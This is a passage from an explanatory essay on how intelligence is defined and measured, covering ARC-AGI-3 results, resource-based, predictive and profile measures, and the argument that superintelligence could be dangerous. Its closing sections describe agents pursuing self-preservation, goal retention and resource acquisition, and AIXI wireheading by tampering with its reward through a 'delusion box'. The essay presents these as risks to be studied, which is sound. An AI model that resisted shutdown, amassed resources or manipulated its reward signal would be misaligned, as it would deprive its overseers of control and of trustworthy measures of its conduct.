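With a baseline of 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A system that beats the baseline gets a small, capped bonus. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. Suppose a system matches the human baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%.

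To set the human baseline, ARC Prize recorded 486 people trying 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two finished it. Successful attempts typically took about eight minutes. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who gave up do not affect it. A score of 100% therefore corresponds to a person who can complete the game, and many testers failed to complete some of the games they tried.

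Counting actions measures how much a player has to try out in a game before mastering it, which is one part of experience in Chollet's sense. He suggested something similar in 2019, writing that a better test would let the solver ask for new examples and would count how much feedback it needed. The action count still leaves out everything a system learned before the game began.

### How the games resemble Legg and Hutter's environments

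A player of ARC-AGI-3, like an agent in Legg and Hutter's framework, repeatedly observes and acts in an environment whose rules it does not know. Each game could be translated into an environment in their framework. The environment would give no reward until the player finished a level, and then a smaller reward the more actions the player had used. The rewards could never add up to more than 1, and a system's ARC-AGI-3 score would be its average value across the games.

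Every game has the same weight, whereas Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. People also designed the games to interest other people, so the games have far more recognisable structure than the random programs in the AIQ test. The games involve no chance, and the player can undo moves or restart a level, so the test barely measures how well a system avoids irreversible mistakes.

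The player also gets no running reward. The standard instructions tell a language model that it is playing a game and should win, but the model has to work out what winning means from what it sees. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this goal-setting. "Goal discovery" would be more accurate, because the designers chose the goal and the player has to find it.

### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

No leading model scored above about 0.5% at the launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% and 0.18% for the next two models, and Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, put the best verified score in July at 7.78%. Then scores rose very quickly. These are results on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish but uses to test commercial models:

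| Model | When reported (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard harness understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

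According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels with the provider's harness, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The human testers cost about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each they solved.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the software around the model, citing the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. The model would not have scored 99.9% without that software. But OpenAI's harness mainly keeps the model from losing its own reasoning between moves, and the human testers could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

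Other harnesses include a strategy for playing, which is a better reason for suspicion. A team at Duke University built one with three of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on BP35, also a public game. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as proof that engineered harnesses do not carry over to new games, but the evidence is mixed, since the team had not worked with either game and the harness helped with one of them.

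Zeng and colleagues got about 99% on the public games with a harness called Schema. It makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves within that program. But the public games are easier than the private ones, and anyone can study them in advance. ARC Prize demonstrated the problem when it released a program that replays human moves and scores 100% on the public games.

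### Reasoning, search or practice

The o3 result fits the idea that developers can get higher scores by using more computation, because a large increase in computing took o3 from 76% to 88%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the ARC-AGI-3 score penalises actions but not internal computation, so a system could simulate thousands of moves and play only the best ones. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra write its own search programs in one experiment with extra tools. But a system has to work out a game's rules before it can simulate the game, and it can learn them only by acting. In 2025, a program that explored as many actions as possible won the preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 with only 12.58%.

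GPT-6 Astra's costs also do not follow o3's pattern, since its more expensive run scored lower. With the provider's harness, it scored 98.6% for $17,332 at the highest reasoning effort and 96.7% for $23,457 with reasoning effort set to none. On ARC-AGI-2, too, the competition's small computing budget makes it unlikely that massive search during the test explains the 91.25% score.

A system that is cheap to run can still depend on a lot of earlier practice. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that NVARC, the 2025 winner, made heavy use of artificially generated puzzles. A developer can repeatedly have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The private tasks would still be new, but each would resemble something the model had practised, making the model a more sophisticated version of Chollet's look-up program.

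Some evidence suggests that models had seen a lot of ARC material. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it presented the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours in the instructions. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. ARC Prize believes that such exposure helps models but does not know how much, or whether developers intended it. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, but developers could still write practice games in the same general style. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize does not say whether OpenAI did so.

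The cleanest test of how much ARC-like training material raises scores would be to train the same model with and without it. Only the developers could do this for the leading models. Outsiders can instead look at how models do on a new format before anyone has had time to prepare for it. By this standard, the early gains were narrow. The score for o3 fell from 53% to 3% when the puzzles became more complex, and every leading model started near zero on ARC-AGI-3. But ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems, so low starting scores partly reflect how it chooses tasks.

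The early models may also have been able to reason about the games but not perceive them properly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3* argues against this because Claude Opus 4.6 could master a game in the same format once it had the right strategy. But that strategy came with code for extracting information from past screens, so it may have helped the model perceive the game as well as plan.

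The best evidence for a real gain in reasoning is that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people did to learn unpublished games that differed from the public ones. ARC Prize also observed it inventing a compact notation for each game's objects and rules. Practice on similar games could have taught it to invent such notations, but it would still have had to work out the rules of each new game. ARC Prize regards the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model is AGI, since the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and goals.

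ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027, will be another chance to see how models perform when they first encounter a new test. Faisal reports that it will focus on inventing new ideas. Most people do not find that easy, so a low score may be weaker evidence of a gap between AI systems and ordinary people than low scores on the earlier versions were.

### Whether efficiency is separate from capability

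CompressARC has only 76,000 adjustable parameters and no training before the test. It learns from one puzzle at a time by looking for the puzzle's shortest description, and it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. GPT-4o scored 5%, although it had read a large part of the internet and could do far more things. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles.

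CompressARC is also a partial test of Chollet's claim that choosing the simplest explanation is not enough. It solves 20% of the tasks, which shows that choosing simple explanations helps a lot on some tasks, but Chollet would expect its failure on the other 80%.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program without neural networks that solves 13% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks for $0.000035 each. That is over 5,000 times cheaper per task than NVARC, which scored 24% on the private evaluation tasks. But AlexNot's designers gave it hand-built detectors for core knowledge. Chollet's formula would count any part of a solution they supplied as a prior, so low cost and small size do not by themselves make a system efficient in his sense.

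ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game in ARC-AGI-3, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. Counting actions was therefore less informative than the designers had hoped.

The comparison with people also depends on which resource is counted. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline but cost roughly twenty times as much. Chollet's formula counts relevant information instead, and nobody has measured how much of each game's solution GPT-6 Astra, or a human player, already had.

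## Measures based on limited resources, prediction or ability profiles

Chollet's formula counts the information a system uses but not the time it spends thinking. Other researchers include time and computing power in their definitions of intelligence. A second group defines intelligence as the ability to predict, and a third replaces the single score with a profile of separate abilities.

### Wang's definition: adapting with too little knowledge and time

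The computer scientist Pei Wang has since 1995 defined intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), spells out the second half as three conditions:

- The system is finite. Its speed and memory are roughly constant, so it has to decide what to spend them on.
- It works in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and an answer loses value the longer it takes.
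- It is open. Any task may come up that the system can read, including one for which it has no method or one that contradicts what it believes.

"Insufficient" is stricter than "limited". A pocket calculator has very limited resources, but they are sufficient because it has a procedure for every sum it accepts and enough time to carry it out. A system can cope with limited resources by refusing any task that is too hard for it, but Wang's third condition rules this out.

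Wang counts an attempt to adapt as adaptation whether or not it works. Suppose a shopkeeper orders more umbrellas after three wet summers, and the fourth is dry. Wang would still call the order adaptive, because he judges it by the shopkeeper's past experience. He considers fixed ability the opposite of intelligence, and calls it instinct in animals and computation in machines. He doesn't claim that intelligence is always better, because a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient in a world that hardly changes. Neither intelligence nor a fixed program works in complete chaos.

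Wang has built a program on these principles, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). It divides its time among many tasks according to their priority and rarely follows any of them to the end. If someone asks it the same question twice, it may reason differently the second time because its beliefs and workload have changed. *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024) also treats learning as necessary for intelligence, arguing that if a machine solves a problem without acquiring any knowledge about it, its developers have really solved it.

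Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes measuring how fast a system's problem-solving score rises, not how high it is. An ordinary program's score stays flat. A typical machine-learning system's score rises during training and then levels off. An adaptive system's score should keep rising. Wang calls the score's height skill and its slope intelligence, and notes the overlap with Chollet's definition. But Chollet divides by the information a system receives, while a slope divides by time, so a system that gets more lessons per day will look more intelligent.

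The slope also fits poorly with Wang's own account of adaptation, because a system's score may fall when the world changes unexpectedly, even if the system adapts sensibly. Wang accepts that a test can only provide evidence about intelligence and that some pairs of systems cannot be ranked.

Chen reports a 2018 survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis in which researchers and engineers rated nine definitions of intelligence. Wang's had the most support, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about clever animals and human experts.

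Wang's definition still involves goals, although it does not require a system to maximise anything or even to succeed. The goals are the tasks that the system receives or sets itself. Knowledge can only be insufficient for something, and in his account it is insufficient for these tasks.

### Dividing performance by cost

Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, kept goal achievement and added a price. His *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) builds on Legg and Hutter's measure and offers two definitions. "Pragmatic general intelligence" is an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, with weights for both. The "efficient" version also takes account of the computing resources the agent uses. If one leaves out the time scale and treats resource use as a known amount, the efficient version is

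$$\Pi_{\text{eff}}(\pi)=\sum_{\mu,\,g}\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\frac{V(\pi,\mu,g)}{Q(\pi,\mu,g)}$$

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment. V is how well agent π achieves the goal, and Q is the amount of computing the agent uses. Without Q, the formula gives pragmatic general intelligence.

Unlike Legg and Hutter, Goertzel gives goals their own symbol, so a goal that takes a long program to state, such as writing a good novel, can have a large weight. He wanted weights that suit the kind of intelligence people and practical AI systems have, which combines some generality with specialisation. In their survey of tests, Legg and Hutter had suggested a milder change, which was to measure complexity relative to background knowledge such as Wikipedia. An environment would then count as simple if it were easy to describe to someone who had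 read Wikipedia.

Dividing by cost has an awkward consequence. Suppose there is only one environment and one goal, each with a weight of 1:

| Agent | Achievement (V) | Computing used (Q) | V / Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful planner | 0.9 | 100 | 0.009 |
| Quick learner | 0.6 | 20 | 0.03 |
| Fixed rule | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The fixed rule wins easily despite achieving almost nothing, because it uses very few resources. Schaul and colleagues chose not to divide reward by time in their proposed test of sampled games for the same reason. One could require a minimum level of achievement, as Chollet does with his skill thresholds, but someone would have to choose that minimum.

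Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) uses the same idea as its working definition of general intelligence. To measure optimisation, Yudkowsky ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and asks how small a target the agent hit:

$$\text{optimisation power}=-\log_2\frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as the actual one}}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

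If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent achieves one of its four favourites, the fraction is 1/256 and the optimisation power is 8 bits. Achieving its single favourite would take 10 bits. Efficiency is optimisation power divided by the resources used. An agent that gets 8 bits from two units of computing is twice as efficient as one that gets 10 bits from five, although the second agent narrowed the outcomes to a set a quarter of the size.

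The number of outcomes depends on how one divides up the world. Describing a room by the position of each chair gives far more possible outcomes than recording only whether it is tidy, and the number of bits may change too. This resembles the problem of choosing a reference machine.

Yudkowsky's measure scores an agent against its own goals. A chess master who loses on purpose gets full credit because he wants to lose, whereas he counts as a bad player under Legg and Hutter's measure. But the tester has to find out the agent's preferences before measuring anything. If the tester infers them from the results, any outcome can look like the one the agent most wanted.

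### Whether a resource clause is "superfluous, or wrong"

Legg and Hutter consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to include limited resources in a definition of intelligence. If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every machine is subject to them, so the definition need not mention them. If they are not, someone might discover a vastly more powerful way of computing, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter object similarly to a test by W. D. Smith that excludes problems for which no reasonably fast method exists, because an agent that could solve some of those problems would surely be more intelligent.

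Legg and Hutter give the example of a rat that is as clever as a human despite its smaller brain. Under both Goertzel's efficient version and Yudkowsky's definition, the rat would be far more intelligent than the human, which is a good argument against dividing performance by the resources used. Legg and Hutter still think this ratio is worth studying. They call it the "efficiency of intelligence" and describe finding the algorithms that maximize it as a key goal of AI research.

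Wang's definition avoids the problem with the rat because it does not divide by resources and so gives no extra credit for a small brain. On this definition, the rat and the human both cope with more demands than they have time and knowledge for.

The claim that the clause is superfluous is harder to defend. AIXI needs unlimited computation, so if intelligence already implied limited resources, AIXI would not be a candidate for it. Legg and Hutter could reply that AIXI is only an upper bound and that every agent anyone can build is finite. But the clause also matters for finite agents. In their framework, the environment waits for each action, and an agent is formally just a rule for choosing actions, which takes no time to apply. Suppose two programs always make the same choices, but one needs a second for each and the other needs a thousand years. They have the same universal intelligence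 because they behave identically in every environment in the sum. The difference in speed would matter to anyone who had to rely on one of them, and Wang's real-time condition takes it into account.

Wang concedes that finiteness sounds trivial, since every real system is finite. He includes it because many theoretical models ignore it, and because a system that takes its limits into account has to manage its resources instead of merely using them.

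The remaining objection is that the clause is wrong, and the two sides have different intuitions about AIXI, an imaginary machine that basically evaluates every possibility and picks the best. Wang says that people do not usually regard this as intelligent, while Legg and Hutter would point to the results. Wang does not call their definition wrong, only different from his and aimed at a different problem. A reasonable compromise is to leave resources out of the definition of what an agent achieves, but to set time limits in any test, as Schaul and colleagues proposed.

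Wang also argues, mistakenly, that AIXI's actions can change its rewards but not its environment, because the environment is a fixed probability distribution. The distribution is fixed, but the probabilities it assigns at each step depend on the whole history, including the agent's past actions. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can go on seeing a broken vase in every later round.

### Why predicting and compressing are the same skill

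A good predictor can always be turned into a good compressor. Suppose a program reads a text one letter at a time and gives a probability for each possible next letter. A method called arithmetic coding turns these forecasts into a short file:

1. Take the numbers from 0 to 1 and divide them into slices, one for each possible first letter. Each slice is as wide as the probability the program gave that letter.
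2. Keep the slice for the letter that actually comes first, and divide it in the same way for the second letter.
3. Continue to the end of the text, then store a number that lies inside the final slice.

If the program gave the three letters of a short message probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final slice is 1/64 wide. Picking out a number in it takes about six binary digits, plus one or two to separate the slice from its neighbours. Anyone with the same program can repeat the steps and recover the message. Each letter adds −log₂ of its probability to the file's length, which is the same loss Sterkenburg uses to score forecasts, so better forecasts produce a smaller file.

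Conversely, a compressor can be used to predict. If it needs three fewer bits to encode a text that ends in one word than the same text ending in another, it implicitly assigns the first ending eight times the probability of the second.

In 1999 Matt Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test with a test of text compression, which gives a numerical score instead of a pass or fail and needs no judges. When Legg and Hutter surveyed the field in 2007, the best programs compressed English to about 1.5 bits per character, while people, who can use their general knowledge and follow an argument, managed the equivalent of about 1 bit. A rate of 1 bit means giving the correct next character a probability of 50%, as a geometric average, and 1.5 bits corresponds to about 35%.

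Legg and Hutter connect compression to the Turing test. A machine fails that test when it writes something a human would be unlikely to write. A program that could compress human dialogue extremely well could therefore identify likely replies and choose one.

The Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter launched in 2006, applied the idea to a 100 MB extract from Wikipedia. At 1.5 bits per character, 100 million characters of English compress to about 19 MB, and at 1 bit to 12.5 MB. The rules count the size of the decompression program as well as the compressed file, so nobody can win by hiding the text inside the program. This also penalises large language models, since a model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 140 GB, 1,400 times as much as the extract. Mahoney's test measures how well a program predicts, whatever it has read before, while the prize also counts prior knowledge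 against the program, much as Chollet's formula does.

Legg and Hutter doubted that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI. They also noted that a young child knows a great deal about dealing with the world but could use little of that knowledge to compress an encyclopedia. Language models have weakened the first objection, but not the second. Developers start by training these models to predict text, and the resulting models can do a wide range of other work. But developers then train them further to follow instructions and use tools, so prediction alone did not produce the agents that people use today.

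### Why a good predictor need not act

A system can predict well without having goals or taking actions. A program could predict exactly how much reward each lever in the earlier AIXI example would give and still have no rule for choosing one. AIXI pulls a lever only because Hutter gave it a rule for choosing actions as well as a way to predict. Legg and Hutter therefore criticise tests that measure only prediction, including the C-Test. They say that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

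Cope and McBurney (2021), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, define how well an agent understands a subject as the product of several factors. One is how compactly the agent stores what it knows about the subject. Another measures how well the agent can use that knowledge, through a version of universal intelligence restricted to environments where an ideal agent would need the knowledge to succeed. An agent that stores its knowledge perfectly but cannot use it therefore has an understanding of zero.

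In Legg and Hutter's terms, a prediction test is a very unusual set of environments in which forecasts are the actions and accuracy is the reward. The goal is the same in every environment, and nothing the agent does affects what happens next. A definition based on prediction therefore leaves out most of what people mean by pursuing a goal. It consists of a scoring rule and the tester's choice of what to predict. A tester who picks Wikipedia will favour different programs from one who picks video of children playing.

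### Chen's proposal: prediction plus benefit

Chen's paper *On the universal definition of intelligence*, from January 2026, tries to improve on earlier definitions by combining prediction with action. Chen judges six of them by four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap devised for defining scientific concepts and that Wang had already applied to intelligence. A definition should be close to the ordinary meaning of the word, exact, fruitful for research and simple. Chen gives a verdict on each definition, without a numbered ranking:

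| Intelligence as | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| IQ score | Precise, and useful for studying people | A machine's score may not reflect its other abilities |
| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how developers test AI | "Complex" has no exact meaning |
| Maximising reward | Simple | People and machines have no common reward to compare |
| Adapting to environments | Simple, with wide support among experts | So broad that it includes bacteria |
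| Learning efficiency | Encourages work on better learning methods | Makes children more intelligent than adults |
| Predicting | Easy to test, and helps explain the other definitions | Includes weather-forecasting systems |

Chen classes both Wang's definition and Legg and Hutter's as definitions based on adaptation. The objection about bacteria is weak against a measure that comes in degrees, since Legg and Hutter can give a bacterium a very low score. Chen also argues that reward maximisation favours greed. In a well-known experiment, children could eat a marshmallow at once or wait and get more, and Chen says that a measure of reward at each moment would score the child who did not wait higher. Legg and Hutter add up reward over the whole interaction, so the patient child scores higher on their measure.

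Chen considers prediction the most promising of the six but finds that it leaves out action. Two people both predict rain, and only one takes an umbrella. If intelligence is just prediction, they are equally intelligent. Chen therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". It has three parts:

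- Spontaneous prediction is slow and deliberate, such as planning a route or forming a hypothesis, and the person revises it as new information arrives.
- Reactive prediction is fast and relies on recognising patterns, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck.
- "Gainability" is the ability to benefit, which includes thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be.

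Suppose two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and rents them out at harvest time. Their predictions are equally good, but Chen counts the second person as more intelligent because that person gained more from the prediction.

The proposal has no formula, so it does not specify how to compare someone who predicts well but gains little with someone who predicts poorly but gains a lot. Chen says that a person with many ideas and poor predictions can still be highly intelligent, but does not say how many ideas make up for a given number of errors.

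Chen also argues that current AI systems cannot count as intelligent because they lack spontaneous prediction and have no benefit of their own to pursue. The first reason is hard to reconcile with later results on ARC-AGI-3, where models explored unfamiliar games, worked out the rules and planned their moves. The second depends on what counts as a benefit.

Chen's definition still involves goals because it refers to "benefit." Chen lets the subject decide what is valuable, so people who sacrifice themselves for their families can be acting intelligently. In the suggested tests, however, the tester decides. To test a laundry robot, Chen would simulate the weather, ask the robot when to hang out the clothes and when to bring them in, and then measure how wet they were. Here the tester has chosen dry clothes as the benefit. Chen recommends such simulations partly because they make it easy to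 give people and machines the same aim.

### Separating capability from generality

A single score always produces a ranking, but when systems are compared by a profile of several abilities, one system ranks above another only if it is at least as good in every respect. Wang accepts this kind of partial ranking.

José Hernández-Orallo, who co-created the C-Test and the anytime test, later worked with colleagues to split general intelligence into capability and generality. Their method, published in 2021 as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, arranges tasks by difficulty and records how often a system succeeds at each level. Capability is how much the system solves overall, and generality is how consistently it solves tasks up to its limit. A perfectly general system solves all tasks below some level of difficulty and none above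 it.

Suppose there are five difficulty levels with ten tasks each. System A solves every task on the three easiest levels and none on the other two. System B solves six tasks on each level. Both solve 30 tasks, so they have the same capability, but A is more general because B fails some very easy tasks while solving some very hard ones. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had asked which of two such systems was more intelligent. The newer method avoids the question by reporting both capability and generality.

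A system that can do all very easy tasks but no harder ones is highly general in Hernández-Orallo's sense, which differs from breadth in the everyday sense. A system's measured generality also depends on how the tester defines difficulty. If hard tasks are those that most people fail, a program that multiplies huge numbers but cannot tie a shoelace looks very uneven. It may look less uneven if difficulty is the amount of computation a task requires.

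Hernández-Orallo also worked on a 2025 study led by Lexin Zhou, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which builds fuller profiles of language models. The researchers rate each test question on 18 scales for demands such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it requires. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Researchers can check a profile by using it to predict which new questions the model will get right, which nobody has been able to do with a universal intelligence score.

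### AGI as a list of human abilities

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a profile based on human psychology in *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew out of Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence and underlies many modern IQ tests. It has ten headings, each worth 10% of the total:

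- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. The scores show how uneven progress was up to 2025, but they don't measure how close current systems are to AGI because both models are now out of date.

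Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can be misleading, and the profile is more informative. A system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would be like a brilliant person with amnesia. The equal weights are also a choice, since the psychological theory doesn't imply that hearing matters exactly as much as reasoning.

In 2007, Legg and Hutter had already criticised a similar proposal by Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski. It called an agent intelligent exactly when it does very well on every recognised test made for people, and was later extended to tests of artistic creativity and mechanical ability. Legg and Hutter replied that anyone who goes beyond the standard tests has to decide again what to include, and that such tests are too centred on humans. Being human-centred is less of a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who set out to define human-level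 AI and not intelligence in general. Wang's objection to IQ tests for machines is more relevant to them, because developers can train a system for each heading separately.

A profile of this kind does not require the system to have a goal of its own. Every test question has a right answer, so the goal comes from the question and lasts only until the question is over. The profile also has no category for pursuing an aim over weeks or months. Two systems could get identical scores even if one did nothing between questions and the other was always working on a project of its own.

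## From goal achievement to the claim that superintelligence is dangerous

The best-known argument that superintelligence would be dangerous relies on a definition of intelligence much like Legg and Hutter's. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then a superintelligent machine will usually achieve its goals. People would be in danger if one of those goals was harmful to them.

### How the definition entered accounts of superintelligence

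Legg made this connection himself in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), which presents AIXI as a theoretical model of a superintelligent agent. He argued that the human brain is unlikely to be the best possible thinking machine. It weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, and its nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, compared with 300 million for the wires on a microchip. A superintelligent machine could by definition achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments, and Legg thought this would come close to absolute power. He thought that "power amplifies intention", but did not predict that the machine would be hostile, and he believed careful preparation might lead to great prosperity.

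"By definition" is too strong. A universal intelligence score is an average over all computable environments, and the real world is only one of them. If the real world took 1,000 bits to describe, an agent could fail in it completely and lose only about 10^(−301) of its score. A high score is therefore evidence of power in the real world only if agents that do well in many simple environments can also learn this one, which is plausible but does not follow from the formula.

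In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the two main theses behind the argument. He uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Like Legg and Hutter, he is interested in how well an agent finds ways to reach an end, whatever the end is. But unlike their agent, which receives its goal from the environment as a reward, Bostrom's agent has a goal of its own.

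In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues used the universal intelligence score to explain what they mean by AGI and superintelligence. They describe AGI as a system that does most cognitive tasks about as well as the median person, and a superintelligence as one that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every field of human interest. They imagine groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The upper limit is AIXI, which nobody can build, though increasingly powerful systems could approximate it.

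Genewein and colleagues say their use of the score is "not literal". They use it mainly to support the idea that intelligence comes in degrees, so they don't need an exact threshold for superintelligence. Their version is more useful than the original formula for thinking about danger, because it concerns tasks that matter to people in the real world. But a theorem about AIXI does not automatically apply to a system that outperforms ten thousand experts. They also stress that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful. For example, many experiments can't be sped up, and some computing problems may have no fast solution.

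### The argument step by step

Put together, these ideas give the following argument:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
2. A superintelligent system would have far more of this ability than people have.
3. Almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)
4. Most final goals give a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. (This is the instrumental convergence thesis.)
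5. Therefore a superintelligent system would be dangerous by default.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on a beach, calculating the decimals of pi and making as many paperclips as possible. He argues that the search for a good plan works the same way whatever the plan is for, so a very intelligent machine could have any of these goals. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to store a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

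Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that an odd goal need not be a sign of low intelligence. A man cares about his future suffering in the normal way, except that he never minds the prospect of suffering on a Tuesday. Parfit calls this irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but says the man could still be excellent at planning and therefore highly intelligent.

The instrumental convergence thesis concerns goals that an agent adopts because they help with something else. Bostrom lists five that would help with a wide range of final goals:

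- staying in existence
- keeping the same final goals
- becoming more intelligent
- improving technology
- acquiring resources

An agent that wants to make paperclips will probably make more of them if it continues to exist and keeps that goal. It therefore has a reason to preserve itself and its goal, even if it doesn't fear death. Some writers call these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom finds the word misleading. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, and nobody would say that they have a drive to do so. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* instead calls these tendencies "unintended instrumental actions".

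A modest goal may not remove the incentive to gather resources. Suppose an agent only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to count them again, and then to check the counting equipment. Each check makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. If it maximises the probability of success and there is no penalty for extra checks, it has no reason to stop.

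Bostrom also lists circumstances in which convergence fails. If resources are hard to gather or use, an agent may find that getting more isn't worth the effort. Rivals may already have taken the available resources. An agent might also change its final goal on purpose, for example to show potential partners that it will keep its promises. Bostrom's conclusion is weaker than the last line of the argument above. He says that people cannot assume a superintelligence would share their values or leave them alone, not that it would be dangerous by default.

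### Why AIXI would take control of its reward

AIXI is a clear formal example of a goal that leads to unwanted behaviour. Its designers would send it a high reward when they were satisfied. But AIXI maximises the reward rather than their satisfaction, so it would do better by setting the reward itself if it could. Researchers call this wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a special kind of reward hacking. In the more familiar kind, a game-playing program might exploit a bug that inflates its score, and the designers can respond by choosing a better reward. In wireheading, the agent interferes with how the reward is measured, so the designers have to keep it from controlling its reward signal.

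*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the difference with a simple equation:

$$r=d_s(\check r)$$

Here ř is the reward the agent should get, r is the reward it receives, and d_s represents any tampering in the current state of the world, s. Without tampering, r and ř are the same. If the agent tampers with its sensor so that the sensor always reports 1, r is 1 whatever ř is.

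Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward, according to *Delusion Box*. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked through the idea for agents closely modelled on AIXI. They imagined a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to change what it perceives. Let P be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that such a box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent compares two options:

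$$\text{Use the box: at least } P\times 1$$
$$\text{Do not use it: at most } P\times\bar r+(1-P)\times 1$$

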